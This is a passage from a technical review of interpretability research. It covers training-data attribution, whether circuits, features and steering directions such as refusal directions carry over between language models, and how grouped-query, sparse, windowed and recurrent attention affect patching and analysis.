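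They argue that a document's past influence differs from its future value. A text that taught a model basic arithmetic may add nothing once the model has mastered it, while a harder text that had no effect early in training may become useful later. A high influence score is therefore not a reason to include more documents like it. Estimates of past influence also depend on the change being considered. An estimate of the effect of removing a document, for example, need not hold for giving it slightly more weight or for replacing a whole mixture of data.

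Attribution scores can support the claim that certain documents contributed to a behaviour, but not that a property those documents share is the reason. For example, the influential documents may all be dialogues even though the scores depend on a few common words. To show that the property predicts anything, researchers need to test it on data they did not use to find it. To show that changing the data helps, they have to make the change, train a model, and check for damage to other abilities. Even if the change works, the explanation that inspired it may still be wrong.

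They also propose a test of their position. A developer would use attribution to derive a rule for selecting data, apply the rule to a new body of text, and compare it with methods that need less compute, such as a classifier that rates text quality. Every method would get the same total compute, including the compute spent on attribution. If rules from attribution don't outperform the other methods, the position is refuted. The toxicity study comes closest to such a test, but Matlin and colleagues point out that it used one body of text and did not compare its selections with those of a low-compute classifier given the same total compute.

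The proposal would make proxies easier to judge. Once written down, a rule such as "leave out passages with this kind of toxic context" does not depend on the proxy's gradients. A developer can test a rule derived from a small dense transformer on a mixture of experts or a hybrid, and the result does not depend on whether the two models would have scored individual documents similarly.

A rule that improves the next model is useful to a developer, but it would not help an auditor who investigates why a deployed model gives harmful advice, or a writer who seeks payment for the use of her work. Both need to know what the deployed model learned from, and the rule could succeed for reasons unrelated to that model's behaviour. They need evidence about its own training data, preferably from retraining. For a closed model, usually only the developer can provide that evidence.

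## Carrying circuits, features and directions between dense transformers

Component attribution does not need the target's training data, but its results describe parts of one model. Head 6 in layer 4 of a proxy, for example, has no obvious counterpart in a target with more layers and more heads. A finding can still carry over in three ways. The two models may use the same algorithm, meaning the same steps in the same order, even if different heads carry them out. They may have matching features, which respond to the same text and have the same effect in both models. Or a researcher may be able to take a direction from one model's activations, convert it to the other model's coordinates, and use it there.

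Evidence that one kind of finding (a circuit, feature or direction) carries over between models is not automatically evidence that another kind does. Nearly all the models in this section are dense transformers with softmax attention, so the studies test the effect of changing model size or family within one architecture class.

### One algorithm at several sizes

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) provided good evidence that small and large models can share an algorithm. It examined circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many checkpoints during training. In the best-known task, the prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should prefer "Mary" to "John" as the next word.

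To find each circuit, they scored all the connections between components with a gradient-based form of patching. They then searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they corrupted everything else.

The circuit for the John and Mary task has three steps. Some heads first detect that "John" has appeared before. A second group uses this information to keep later heads from attending to "John". In the last step, name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the end of the sentence, while copy suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name. For each step, Tigges and colleagues disabled the heads involved and compared the effect with that of disabling every head that could have affected the step. The identified heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and for over 70% in the last step. This held for models from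 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at every checkpoint tested after the circuit had formed.

The individual heads were much less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, and other heads took over. A claim that this head copies names would therefore have become false later in the same model's training, although the claim about the algorithm stayed true.

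Details also varied with model size and family. Of the models that learned the task, only the smallest did not use heads that detect duplicate tokens. Circuits tended to have more components in larger models. Copy suppression heads improved performance on the task in Pythia but reduced it in GPT-2 small, where researchers first described this circuit.

This was a favourable test, because Pythia is an unusually controlled family and Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can learn. They also left the 6.9B and 12B models out of the circuit search to save compute. They warn that harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways, may show less agreement.

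*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports similar results for three models of about one billion parameters, one of them a mixture of experts. All three formed their basic copying circuits within the first 2% of training, but their later circuits differed in specifics. The paper suggests that screening each new model for a general pattern may be better than expecting a particular circuit to recur.

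### Mechanisms that small models lack

An algorithm can only persist across sizes if the smaller model has it. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) covers a case where smaller models lack the algorithm. It studies how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, picks the right letter in a multiple-choice question.

The methods worked at this size, about 600 times that of GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues found 45 components (32 heads and 13 feed-forward layers) that accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the right letter's score. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance. Working out what the heads represented was harder. Some seemed to look for "the second item in the list", but when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, this explanation accounted for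 only a third to a half of the effect on the loss.

Nobody could have found this circuit in the smaller Chinchilla models. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, was as follows.

| Chinchilla model | Scored by answer letter | Scored by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model did somewhat better than chance when scored on the text of the answers, so it had some of the knowledge but could not connect an answer to its letter. The cause may be the training data rather than the model's size. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that multiple-choice questions were rare in that data. If so, a 7B model trained on more of them might well have the circuit.

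Hanna and Ameisen also looked inside the smaller models, which makes their study of Qwen3 more informative about why a proxy fails. Under their strict standard for planning, a feature for a future word must cause the model both to produce that word later and to write something earlier that prepares for it. Finding the future word in the activations is not enough, because a model that always continues "0, 2, 4, 6" has predictable future tokens without planning.

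For the accountant prompt, the researchers counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at "is" and either raised the score of the planned word or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. The 14B model had many planning features active whether or not it chose the right article. The 4B and 8B models had far fewer when they wrongly chose "a" than when they correctly chose "an". Only the two smallest models, which seldom had any such features active, can fairly be said to lack the mechanism, while the middle two have an unreliable version of it.

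In one control, amplifying randomly chosen features did not improve performance, so the models were not just responding to a disturbance. In another, amplifying the planning features while freezing all other features had a much weaker effect than the normal intervention. The "accountant" feature therefore acts largely through other features, particularly those for saying an article, rather than simply by pointing in a similar direction to "an".

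A second task tests planning separately from knowledge. The prompt "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with "is", because one dog remains. Models below 14B could calculate the answer but still produced the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog". Like the 7B Chinchilla, they contained the information but did not use it where the task required it.

To test planning over a longer range, Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 opening lines of rhyming couplets, and the 14B model completed about 60% of them with a rhyme. They then weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so these features help choose the final word. But the words leading up to it were no better suited to the new rhyme than the original words.

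These results are compatible with those from Pythia. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that almost all their models could do, so they could show that models capable of a simple task tend to do it in the same way, but not that a small model has the mechanisms behind abilities that appear only in larger ones. Testing whether the proxy can do the task is a sensible first step, though a proxy that often fails can still contain part of the mechanism, as the 4B and 8B Qwen3 models do.

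### Circuits and features in different families

There is less evidence on whether circuits carry over between model families. Hanna and Ameisen note that earlier work found similar circuits for multi-step reasoning in Gemma 2 2B and Claude, although Claude is far larger. This suggests that the general algorithm may carry over, but circuits with similar diagrams can still differ in their details.

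*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) compared models more systematically, grouping each model's tasks by how well the circuit for one task could perform another. The groupings for Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-2B correlated with one another at 0.95 to 0.98, while those for Llama-3.1-8B correlated with the others at only 0.45 to 0.59. Gemma was therefore a better guide to Qwen3 than Llama was, although Llama-3.1-8B is closer in size to Qwen3-8B. The comparison only covers which tasks share components, so models with similar groupings could still perform each task differently.

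The same behaviour can also depend on very different numbers of heads in different models. Induction heads continue a repeated pattern by finding its earlier occurrence. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) reports that breaking this ability required disabling 22 heads in Pythia-1.4B and 28 in Pythia-6.9B, but only two to six in three Qwen2.5 models. The families also use different types of attention, so the comparison cannot show which difference is responsible. Whatever the cause, someone who studied only Qwen2.5 might expect a few heads to control this behaviour in every dense transformer.

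It is harder to say whether two models have the same features. Hanna and Ameisen used one rule to find planning features at every model size, which shows that features with the same role occur in several models, but they did not match individual features between models. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lan and colleagues in which SAE features recurred across models. Any such result has to be compared with how much two SAEs trained on the same model differ.

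### Converting a direction from one model to another

Directions are easier to test than features, because a researcher can convert a direction from one model for use in another and see whether it works. The conversion is necessary because the models' residual streams may have different widths, such as 2,048 and 4,096 numbers, and even when the widths match, the same coordinate has unrelated meanings in the two models.

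The usual solution is a linear map. The researcher runs both models on the same prompts and records a residual-stream vector from each. If $x$ is the source model's vector and $y$ the target's, she fits a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$y \approx xW + b$$

The source model is the one in which she found the direction, and plays the part of a proxy.

Steering and reading require different conversions, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains. To steer a model, the researcher adds a vector to its activations. A vector that is added is a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels and she only has to multiply by the map. A probe is instead a set of weights that turns an activation into a score, such as how positive a review is. To use it on the target, she can convert the target's activation back to the source's coordinates and apply the original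 weights. With column vectors and a map $M$ from target to source,

$$w^{\top}(M h_{\text{target}} + b) = (M^{\top}w)^{\top}h_{\text{target}} + w^{\top}b$$

so the converted probe has weights $M^{\top}w$. If the map is a pure rotation, both rules give the same vector, but otherwise they can differ. The paper also cautions that a successful transfer shows only that the map matches up useful directions, which does not make the two models' representations identical.

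Armstrong and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They used 11 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and fitted maps for all 110 ordered pairs. All 11 are dense transformers with softmax attention, so the study does not show whether a direction would carry over to a different class of architecture.

The researchers carried three tools from one model to another. The first was a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activation on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones. Adding it to a model's activations makes the model decline requests it would normally answer. The second was a correctness direction, which ranks the possible answers to a question. It was the difference between the right answer's activation and those of the wrong answers, averaged over 50 questions. The third was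 a probe that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

For the first two tools, they measured how much of the effect of the target's own direction the carried direction reproduced. They called this share recovery:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

Here $E_0$ is the result without the tool, $E_{\text{native}}$ the result with a direction found in the target itself, and $E_{\text{carried}}$ the result with the converted direction. At one steering strength, the ten targets refused 2% of harmless prompts without steering and 66% with their own directions. Directions carried with a map fitted on ordinary questions produced refusals on 45%, so

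$$R = \frac{45 - 2}{66 - 2} = \frac{43}{64} \approx 67\%$$

When the map's training data also included instructions like those that define the direction, the rate was 67% and recovery was $65/64$, or about 102%, meaning that the carried direction had slightly more effect than the native one.

The first of these results is higher than the study's main estimate of 54%. For the example, Armstrong and colleagues averaged the refusal rates from one run at one strength. For the main estimate, they calculated recovery separately for each pair, at a strength suited to the target, and averaged over five runs. The main estimate covers 100 pairs instead of 110 because Mistral-7B's own refusal direction had too little effect for the model to serve as a target.

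| What the map was fitted on | Refusal, by addition | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Accuracy of review probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
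| Control: random source direction, carried | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |
| Control: random direction in the target | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

The targets' own review probes were right 89.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ARC is a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. Negative recovery means answers chosen using the direction were worse than the target's own.

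The controls rule out the possibility that any sufficiently strong steering makes a model refuse. In one example, Armstrong and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B to name three jobs related to computer programming while steering it with a direction from Qwen2.5-7B. The model listed three jobs as usual when they used the map fitted on ordinary questions, but replied that it could not help when they used the better map.

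Model size and family made little difference to how well refusal directions transferred once the map was fitted using task prompts. A direction carried from the 1B Llama to the 70B Llama recovered 101%, and one carried from the 70B model to the 1B model recovered 96%. *VERS* (2026) also steered larger Qwen3 models with a direction from the 1.7B model, after tuning the steering strength for each larger model.

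ARC was an exception. Directions from the two smallest source models recovered from −25% to 89% in the targets, while directions from every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered 86% or more. The two smallest models' own correctness directions had barely improved their answers on ARC, or had made them worse, so the map had little useful to transfer.

### Why the prompts used for the map matter

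In the table, the choice of prompts used to fit the map affects recovery more than anything else. Armstrong and colleagues' explanation is that a map can carry a direction properly only if the source model's activations varied along that direction during fitting.

They fit the map by ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda$ for large entries in $W$. For the main directions of variation in the fitting data, the penalty has a simple effect. If $s^2$ is the total squared variation of the source's activations along such a direction, the map shrinks whatever lies along it by the factor

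$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\lambda}$$

The map preserves 90% of a direction when $s^2$ is nine times $\lambda$, but only 10% when $s^2$ is a ninth of $\lambda$. School maths problems contain almost nothing that separates harmful from harmless instructions, so a map fitted on them nearly erases the refusal direction.

The coverage score $c$ is the share of a direction's length that remains after this shrinking. If the two models' activations really are related linearly, the angle $\theta$ between the carried direction and the target's own satisfies, on average over noise,

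$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

where $\kappa$ depends on the pair of models and is at least 1. The map fitted on ordinary questions covers the refusal direction with $c = 0.88$. In the best case, with $\kappa = 1$, the two directions are then at most about 28 degrees apart. Task prompts raise $c$ to 0.995, which lowers the limit to about 6 degrees.

The measured results fit this account. For refusal, runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. Coverage depends on what the activations represent, so a similar topic is not enough. The ordinary questions used to fit the map included 600 from ARC, but none were paired with a proposed answer, as the correctness direction requires. This is probably why that direction recovered only 16%.

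Coverage also explains some earlier failures. When Armstrong and colleagues fitted a map on one subject area, it predicted the target's activations fairly well there, but on other subjects it usually did worse than guessing their average activation. Fitting the map on all nine areas together removed the problem. However, researchers cannot use coverage to choose a source model, because it had no relation to refusal recovery among pairs whose maps were fitted on the same ordinary questions.

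This makes the recovery of 102% less surprising. A map trained on harmful and harmless instructions learns to predict the target's activations on both, and the target's refusal direction is the difference between the average activations on each. If the map predicts these activations well, the carried direction must be close to the target's own, which already works. The result is good evidence that the two models separate these instructions in linearly related ways. Armstrong and colleagues also take it as evidence that the mechanism corresponds, but they did not examine which heads and layers produce the direction or respond to it. The 54% result is in some ways more informative, because that map was not trained on the instructions that separate the two groups.

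For refusal, the transfer also saves no work, since 16 prompts of each kind are enough to find the direction in the target itself. Transferring the other two tools does save work. Without labelled answers, the best direction Armstrong and colleagues could build in the target recovered −14% on ARC and 86% on TruthfulQA, while the transferred directions recovered 88% and 98%.

### Similarity before and after the decision

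A second approach compares all of two models' activations at once, without carrying anything over. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, did this for 14 models from eight families on 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and truthfulness, with two 70B-class models as a check. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations, with one row per prompt and each column shifted to average zero. Then

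$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1. It is high when prompts that are close together in one model are also close together in the other, and it does not change if someone rotates or uniformly rescales either set of activations. If each model produced only a single number per prompt, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two lists of numbers.

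Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the first point where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 in the layers before this point, which they call pre-decision, and 0.274 in the post-decision layers after it. They conclude that models encode inputs similarly but reason differently, so findings about early processing should transfer between models, but findings about reasoning in late layers probably will not.

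A probe that Usama and Chang trained to predict one model's correctness predicted another model's with 66% accuracy, only about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. They do not explain how they applied a probe to a model with activations of a different width. They also tested whether shared information affects the answers by removing the part of the activations that best predicted correctness. This changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of the models' answers, depending on the test. The 1.5% is weak evidence because it comes from the five problems that all 14 models had solved. The 5.5% comes from a larger set, so it is better evidence that this information has little effect on the answer.

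A larger problem for their conclusion is that, in their own comparison, models with random parameters had a higher average CKA (0.864) than trained models (0.612). Random models have learned nothing, so a high CKA between two trained models need not mean that they learned similar things. Presumably, prompts with many words in common produce similar activations in almost any transformer. The pre-decision average of 0.875 is close to the average for random models, although the two may not cover the same layers. It is therefore poor support for the claim that findings about early layers will transfer.

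A low CKA is also hard to interpret. Usama and Chang recorded all activations at the last token of the prompt. Late layers at that position prepare the next token, so two models might differ there because they begin their answers with different words. CKA did not track agreement between answers, since it was higher on problems where two models answered differently (0.951) than where they gave the same answer (0.906).

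### Where the two studies disagree

The two studies conflict on how similar late layers are. Armstrong and colleagues also measured CKA, using 17 instruction-tuned models and ordinary questions. They found 0.84 halfway through the models, 0.85 at nine tenths of their depth and 0.76 in the final block, a much smaller decline than Usama and Chang's fall from 0.875 to 0.274. The different prompts and the way Usama and Chang divided the layers may each explain part of the gap. But Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers elsewhere in their paper, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the lower figure is a weak basis for rejecting a transfer.

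Armstrong and colleagues' CKA values also have a weakness, because they were compared with values for shuffled prompts, which were close to zero, but not with values for random models. Shuffling removes any match between models in which prompts they represent similarly, including the match that random models would have. The steering results avoid this weakness because they depend on directions that change the behaviour of trained models.

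The two papers measured different aspects of correctness. Usama and Chang's probe predicts whether a model will solve a problem, while Armstrong and colleagues' direction picks the right answer from a list. Armstrong and colleagues used the direction only to read activations, not to steer the model, so their results do not show that models use this information when they answer. It is quite possible that correctness can be read in similar ways from many models but has little influence on what they write.

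Armstrong and colleagues changed refusal behaviour by adding a direction to the target model. This shows that the target responds to the direction, but not that it normally depends on that direction alone. Usama and Chang tested dependence by removing a direction, but for correctness rather than refusal, so the two results do not contradict each other.

CKA also summarises all the variation in the activations, while a tool uses a single direction that may account for very little of it. Two models with a low CKA could therefore still share a usable direction. Researchers could test this by fitting maps on Usama and Chang's 800 problems, separately for the layers before and after the decision, and steering with the directions that the maps transfer. If the directions worked equally well in both sets of layers, a low CKA would be no reason to expect a transfer to fail.

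## Models that change attention or replace part of it

Nearly all the circuits, features and directions discussed so far come from models that use softmax attention in every layer. Many large models in 2026 change that attention or replace most of it with recurrent layers. These changes affect what researchers can patch separately and whether there is an attention pattern to inspect.

### Shared and compressed keys and values

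Multi-head attention, the original form, gives each head its own keys and values, while grouped-query attention shares them within a group of heads. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, write the output of head $h$ as

$$O_h = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_h K_{g(h)}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) V_{g(h)}$$

where $g(h)$ is the group that the head belongs to. Each head still has its own attention pattern and output, so a researcher can patch or remove one head's output as before. Patching a key or a value is different. In OLMo 2 32B, 40 query heads share eight sets of keys and values, so a change to one key alters where five heads look. To study one of them alone, she has to give that head its own copy of the key during the patched run.

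Multi-head latent attention makes all the heads in a layer depend on one short vector. The layer compresses the residual stream $h_t$ at each position and rebuilds the keys and values of head $i$ from the result:

$$c_t = W^{D} h_t, \qquad k_{t,i} = W^{K}_i c_t, \qquad v_{t,i} = W^{V}_i c_t$$

A small additional key, shared by all heads, encodes position. The model stores only $c_t$ and this key, which together take up 576 numbers per layer for all 128 heads in DeepSeek V3. Patching $c_t$ changes the keys and values of every head at once, so the effect of changing where the heads attend can't be separated from the effect of changing what they copy. Patching the rebuilt key or value of a single head avoids this. Attention scores are still products of two vectors, so the method that Kamath and colleagues used to split them into pairs of features should still work, though it would have to account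 for some extra matrices and a normalisation step.

### Layers that read only part of the text

In a sliding-window layer, each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Suppose a model has 30 layers in a repeating pattern of five windowed layers and one global layer. Only layers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 can read directly from beyond the window. With 16 heads per layer, that is 80 heads out of 480. If a study finds that few of this model's heads retrieve distant information, much of that result follows from the design. A proxy model with full attention in every layer might do the same retrieval in layer 15, which the target model cannot do because its layer 15 is windowed.

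Distant information can also travel through windowed layers in steps. With a window of 1,024 tokens, each layer can move information forward by up to 1,023 positions. A name 3,000 tokens back could reach the last token within the first three layers, through two intermediate tokens. A researcher who looks only for heads that attend directly from the last token to the name would miss this route.

Short prompts hide the difference between windowed and global layers. The John and Mary prompt has fewer than 20 tokens, so it fits in the 128-token window of MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and the windowed layers can attend to all of it. A circuit found on this prompt may therefore include heads that could not do the same job in a long document. Researchers who want to make a claim about long texts should test the circuit on prompts longer than the window.

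Sparse attention adds a selection step. A small scoring component chooses a set $S_t$ of earlier tokens, and the head divides its attention among those tokens only:

$$A_{t,t'} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_{t'}/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}{\sum_{s \in S_t}\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_{s}/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)} \quad \text{if } t' \in S_t, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

A token may now get no weight because the selector left it out, even if its key matches the query well, so an explanation of the head's behaviour has to cover the selector too. Gradient methods tend to miss the selector's role because a very small change to its scores usually leaves the selected set unchanged. Patching can reveal the selector's role, but if a patch pushes one token out of the set, another takes its place, and the measured effect includes both changes.

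### Which heads a model needs for retrieval

Tan and colleagues, a team at Alibaba, used head-level attribution to decide which softmax heads a model could do without. They started from Qwen3-1.7B, a dense transformer with grouped-query attention. They scored each head by activation patching from a prompt $x'$ with a different answer, and divided the effect by that of changing the whole prompt:

$$\mathrm{IE}_h = \frac{m(x) - m\big(x;\, O_h \leftarrow O_h(x')\big)}{m(x) - m(x')}$$

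where $m$ is the logit of the right answer minus that of the alternative. A value near 1 means that corrupting this head alone destroys the model's preference for the right answer. They held the outputs of later attention layers at their original values, because later heads might otherwise compensate and hide the head's importance. This measures only a head's direct effect, so they then searched separately for heads that act by feeding the important ones. For retrieval from long texts, that search ended after about two rounds.

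Tan and colleagues kept softmax attention in the heads with the highest attribution scores, replaced the others with Gated DeltaNet, and trained the new model to imitate the old one. With seven recurrent heads for every softmax head, the new model matched the long-text performance of a more conventional hybrid with three recurrent layers for every softmax layer. The attribution scores were therefore useful in practice. The result does not show that the replaced heads had contributed nothing, since retraining could have moved their functions to other parts of the model.

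The new design also puts softmax and recurrent heads in the same layer. If other developers adopt it, a list of a model's layers will no longer be enough to show where it uses each mechanism.

Attention sinks may also differ between variants. A sink is a token, often the first in the text, that gets a lot of attention despite containing little relevant information. One common explanation is that softmax weights must add up to one, so a head must assign weight even when no token is useful. Tan and colleagues added a gate to the softmax heads partly to reduce sinks. A windowed layer can't attend to the first token once the text is longer than the window, and a recurrent layer has no weights that must add up to one. Researchers who routinely ignore attention to the first token should therefore check whether doing so still makes sense in the new model.

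### A disputed difference between multi-head and grouped-query models

Usama and Chang claim that single heads matter much more in multi-head models than in grouped-query models. If true, this would be a serious problem for applying older findings to current models, because much of the older research used multi-head models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, while most current models share keys and values among heads. They set the output of one head at a time to zero, at three depths in each of six models, and counted how many answers changed on 30 problems that the model had solved. Zeroing the most influential head tested changed 43–63% of answers in the four models they label multi-head and 20% in the two they label grouped-query.

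The developers' configuration files contradict three of the four multi-head labels.

| Model | Label in the paper | Query heads / key-value heads | Highest rate for one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Multi-head | 12 / 2 | 63.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Multi-head | 32 / 32 | 46.7% |
| Gemma 1 2B | Multi-head | 8 / 1 | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Multi-head | 16 / 2 | 43.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Grouped-query | 8 / 4 | 20.0% |
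| Llama 3.2 3B | Grouped-query | 24 / 8 | 20.0% |

Both Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, and in Gemma 1 2B all the heads share a single set of keys and values. SmolLM2 is the only true multi-head model of the six. With the labels corrected, the grouped-query models range from 20% to 63% and the multi-head model falls within that range, so the data don't support the claim.

Even with correct labels, the comparison would be weak. A rate of 20% is only six problems out of 30, and the models differ in size, training data and number of heads. Usama and Chang acknowledge that removing a whole head disrupts the model broadly, so the rates do not show that the head handles anything specific to the right answer. The induction results in *Architecture, Not Scale* suggest the opposite, since disabling a few heads was enough in Qwen2.5 but not in Pythia, which uses multi-head attention. Settling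 the question would require training models that differ only in how many heads share each set of keys and values.

### What replaces the attention pattern in a recurrent layer

In linear attention, the simplest kind of recurrent layer, the fixed-size state of one head is a matrix $S$, and each token adds its key and value to it:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$$

Suppose a text contains the entry "mango=wood", and the layer stores a vector for "wood" under a key for "mango". A later query that matches the key returns "wood". If the text then changes the entry to "mango=steel", the state contains both values under the same key, and the query returns their sum.

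Gated DeltaNet corrects this by erasing before it writes:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}$$

The factor $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, scales down the whole state. The bracket removes some of what the state holds under the current key, and $\beta_t$ sets how much. If the key has length 1 and $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ both equal 1, the layer deletes "wood" completely before it stores "steel".

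Writing out all the updates gives something similar to an attention pattern. With $M_r = \alpha_r (I - \beta_r k_r k_r^{\top})$, the output is

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} \beta_s \left(q_t^{\top} M_t M_{t-1} \cdots M_{s+1}\, k_s\right) v_s$$

The number multiplying $v_s$ measures how strongly token $t$ reads from token $s$. Unlike softmax weights, these numbers can be negative and need not add up to one. Each also depends on all the tokens between $s$ and $t$, because any of them can erase or weaken what the layer stored. Changing a word in the middle of a text may therefore also change how strongly the last token reads from the beginning.

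Mamba has a different update, but researchers can write it out in a similar way. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, use a version in which the influence of token $s$ on token $t$ includes the factor

$$\exp\left(a \sum_{k=s+1}^{t} \Delta_k\right), \qquad a < 0$$

where $\Delta_k$ is a step size that the model computes from token $k$. If $a = -1$ and every step is 0.05, this factor is about 0.37 after 20 tokens and 0.007 after 100. The model can keep information for longer by computing smaller steps.

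A researcher can also patch the recurrent state itself, which replaces everything the layer has stored up to that point. In a softmax layer, by contrast, patching one token's key or value affects only what later tokens read from that position. To isolate one token's contribution to a recurrent state, the researcher has to change that token's update and rerun the later updates. Barez and colleagues list tracing causal effects through state updates among the questions that earlier research on transformers did not address.

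### Features in Pythia and Mamba

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared the features of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which share a tokenizer and training data. A Mamba block combines moving information between tokens with processing each token, so it has no separate feed-forward layer for a transcoder to imitate. But both models have a residual stream, and the researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on it after every block.

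They ran both models on one million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature $i$, they looked for the Mamba feature $j$ whose activations were most closely correlated with it:

$$\rho_i = \max_j\; \mathrm{corr}\left(v_i^{\text{Pythia}},\, v_j^{\text{Mamba}}\right)$$

The average was 0.74. For comparison, Wang and colleagues matched Pythia's features with those of a second Pythia trained with a different random seed, which gave 0.76, and with those from a second set of SAEs trained on the same Pythia, which gave 0.81. Retraining the model therefore accounts for 0.05 of the gap between 0.81 and 0.74, and changing the architecture accounts for the other 0.02.

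More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95 in Mamba. Matching features also tended to appear at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 usually matched one near layer 12 of Mamba's 24. Single neurons, unlike SAE features, showed almost no similarity between the two models. Repeating the experiment with RWKV, another recurrent model, supported the same conclusions.

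This is fairly strong evidence that the two kinds of model represent many of the same things, but the average may overstate their similarity. The best matches are mostly simple features that respond to a single word, a punctuation mark or a digit. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Mamba also has twice as many layers, and so twice as many SAE features to search for a match, which should raise its score somewhat relative to the second Pythia.

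The correlation also shows only that two features respond to the same text, and they could still have different effects on the output. Wang and colleagues did not test this by changing matched features in both models, so the result is better evidence of what the models represent than of how they use it.

### Induction in a model without attention heads

Wang and colleagues also examined how Mamba continues a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". In a transformer, one head first copies information about the first "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". At the second "Aunt", an induction head uses that information to attend to "Sally" and copy it.

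In Mamba, patching showed that the state in layer 17 mattered most. Each Mamba block has a short convolution that mixes a token with the few tokens just before it. In the example, when the model processes "laughed", the convolution would combine "Aunt" and "Sally", and the layer would write the pair into its state. At the second "Aunt", the model can then retrieve "Sally" from the state.

Both models therefore use the same general algorithm, which is to store the second word of a pair together with the first and look it up when the first appears again. But Mamba stores the pair one token later than a transformer does, a difference the paper calls off-by-one. The reason is unclear, since Mamba could in principle write the information at "Sally". The researchers saw the same delay in an early look at the John and Mary task.

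A claim that the model retrieves the word by matching it to its earlier context would therefore transfer from Pythia to Mamba, but a claim about the position where this happens would not. Someone who patched the state update only at "Sally", because that is where the information is in a transformer, could wrongly conclude that Mamba has no induction circuit. The evidence is limited to one small Mamba model, and Wang and colleagues compared the circuits by inspection, without measuring how similar they are.

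### The claim that only 5% of features transfer

Mohan and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion about features. They report that only 5% transfer between Mamba and a transformer, and that features that look alike often encode different information. They found an activation similarity of 0.78 between the two models, but a functional similarity of only 0.23.

The passage that gives the 5% figure does not define "transferable", so it is unclear exactly what the figure measures. The setup also differs from Wang and colleagues' in several ways.

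| | Wang and colleagues | Mohan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M | Mamba-130M and GPT-2 small |
| Training data | The same for both | Different |
| SAE | Expands 768 numbers into 24,576 features | Compresses 768 numbers into 230 |
| Result | Mean best-match correlation of 0.74 | 5% of features "transferable" |
| Comparison within one architecture | A second Pythia and a second set of SAEs | None for this figure |

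The difference between the SAEs matters most. An SAE with many more features than inputs can give different concepts their own features, while one that compresses its input has to combine concepts. Mohan and colleagues describe theirs as a summary of the main variation rather than a large dictionary of single-meaning features. Two such summaries could differ even if the models represented the same concepts. Without a comparison between two transformers, it is also unclear whether 5% is unusually low.

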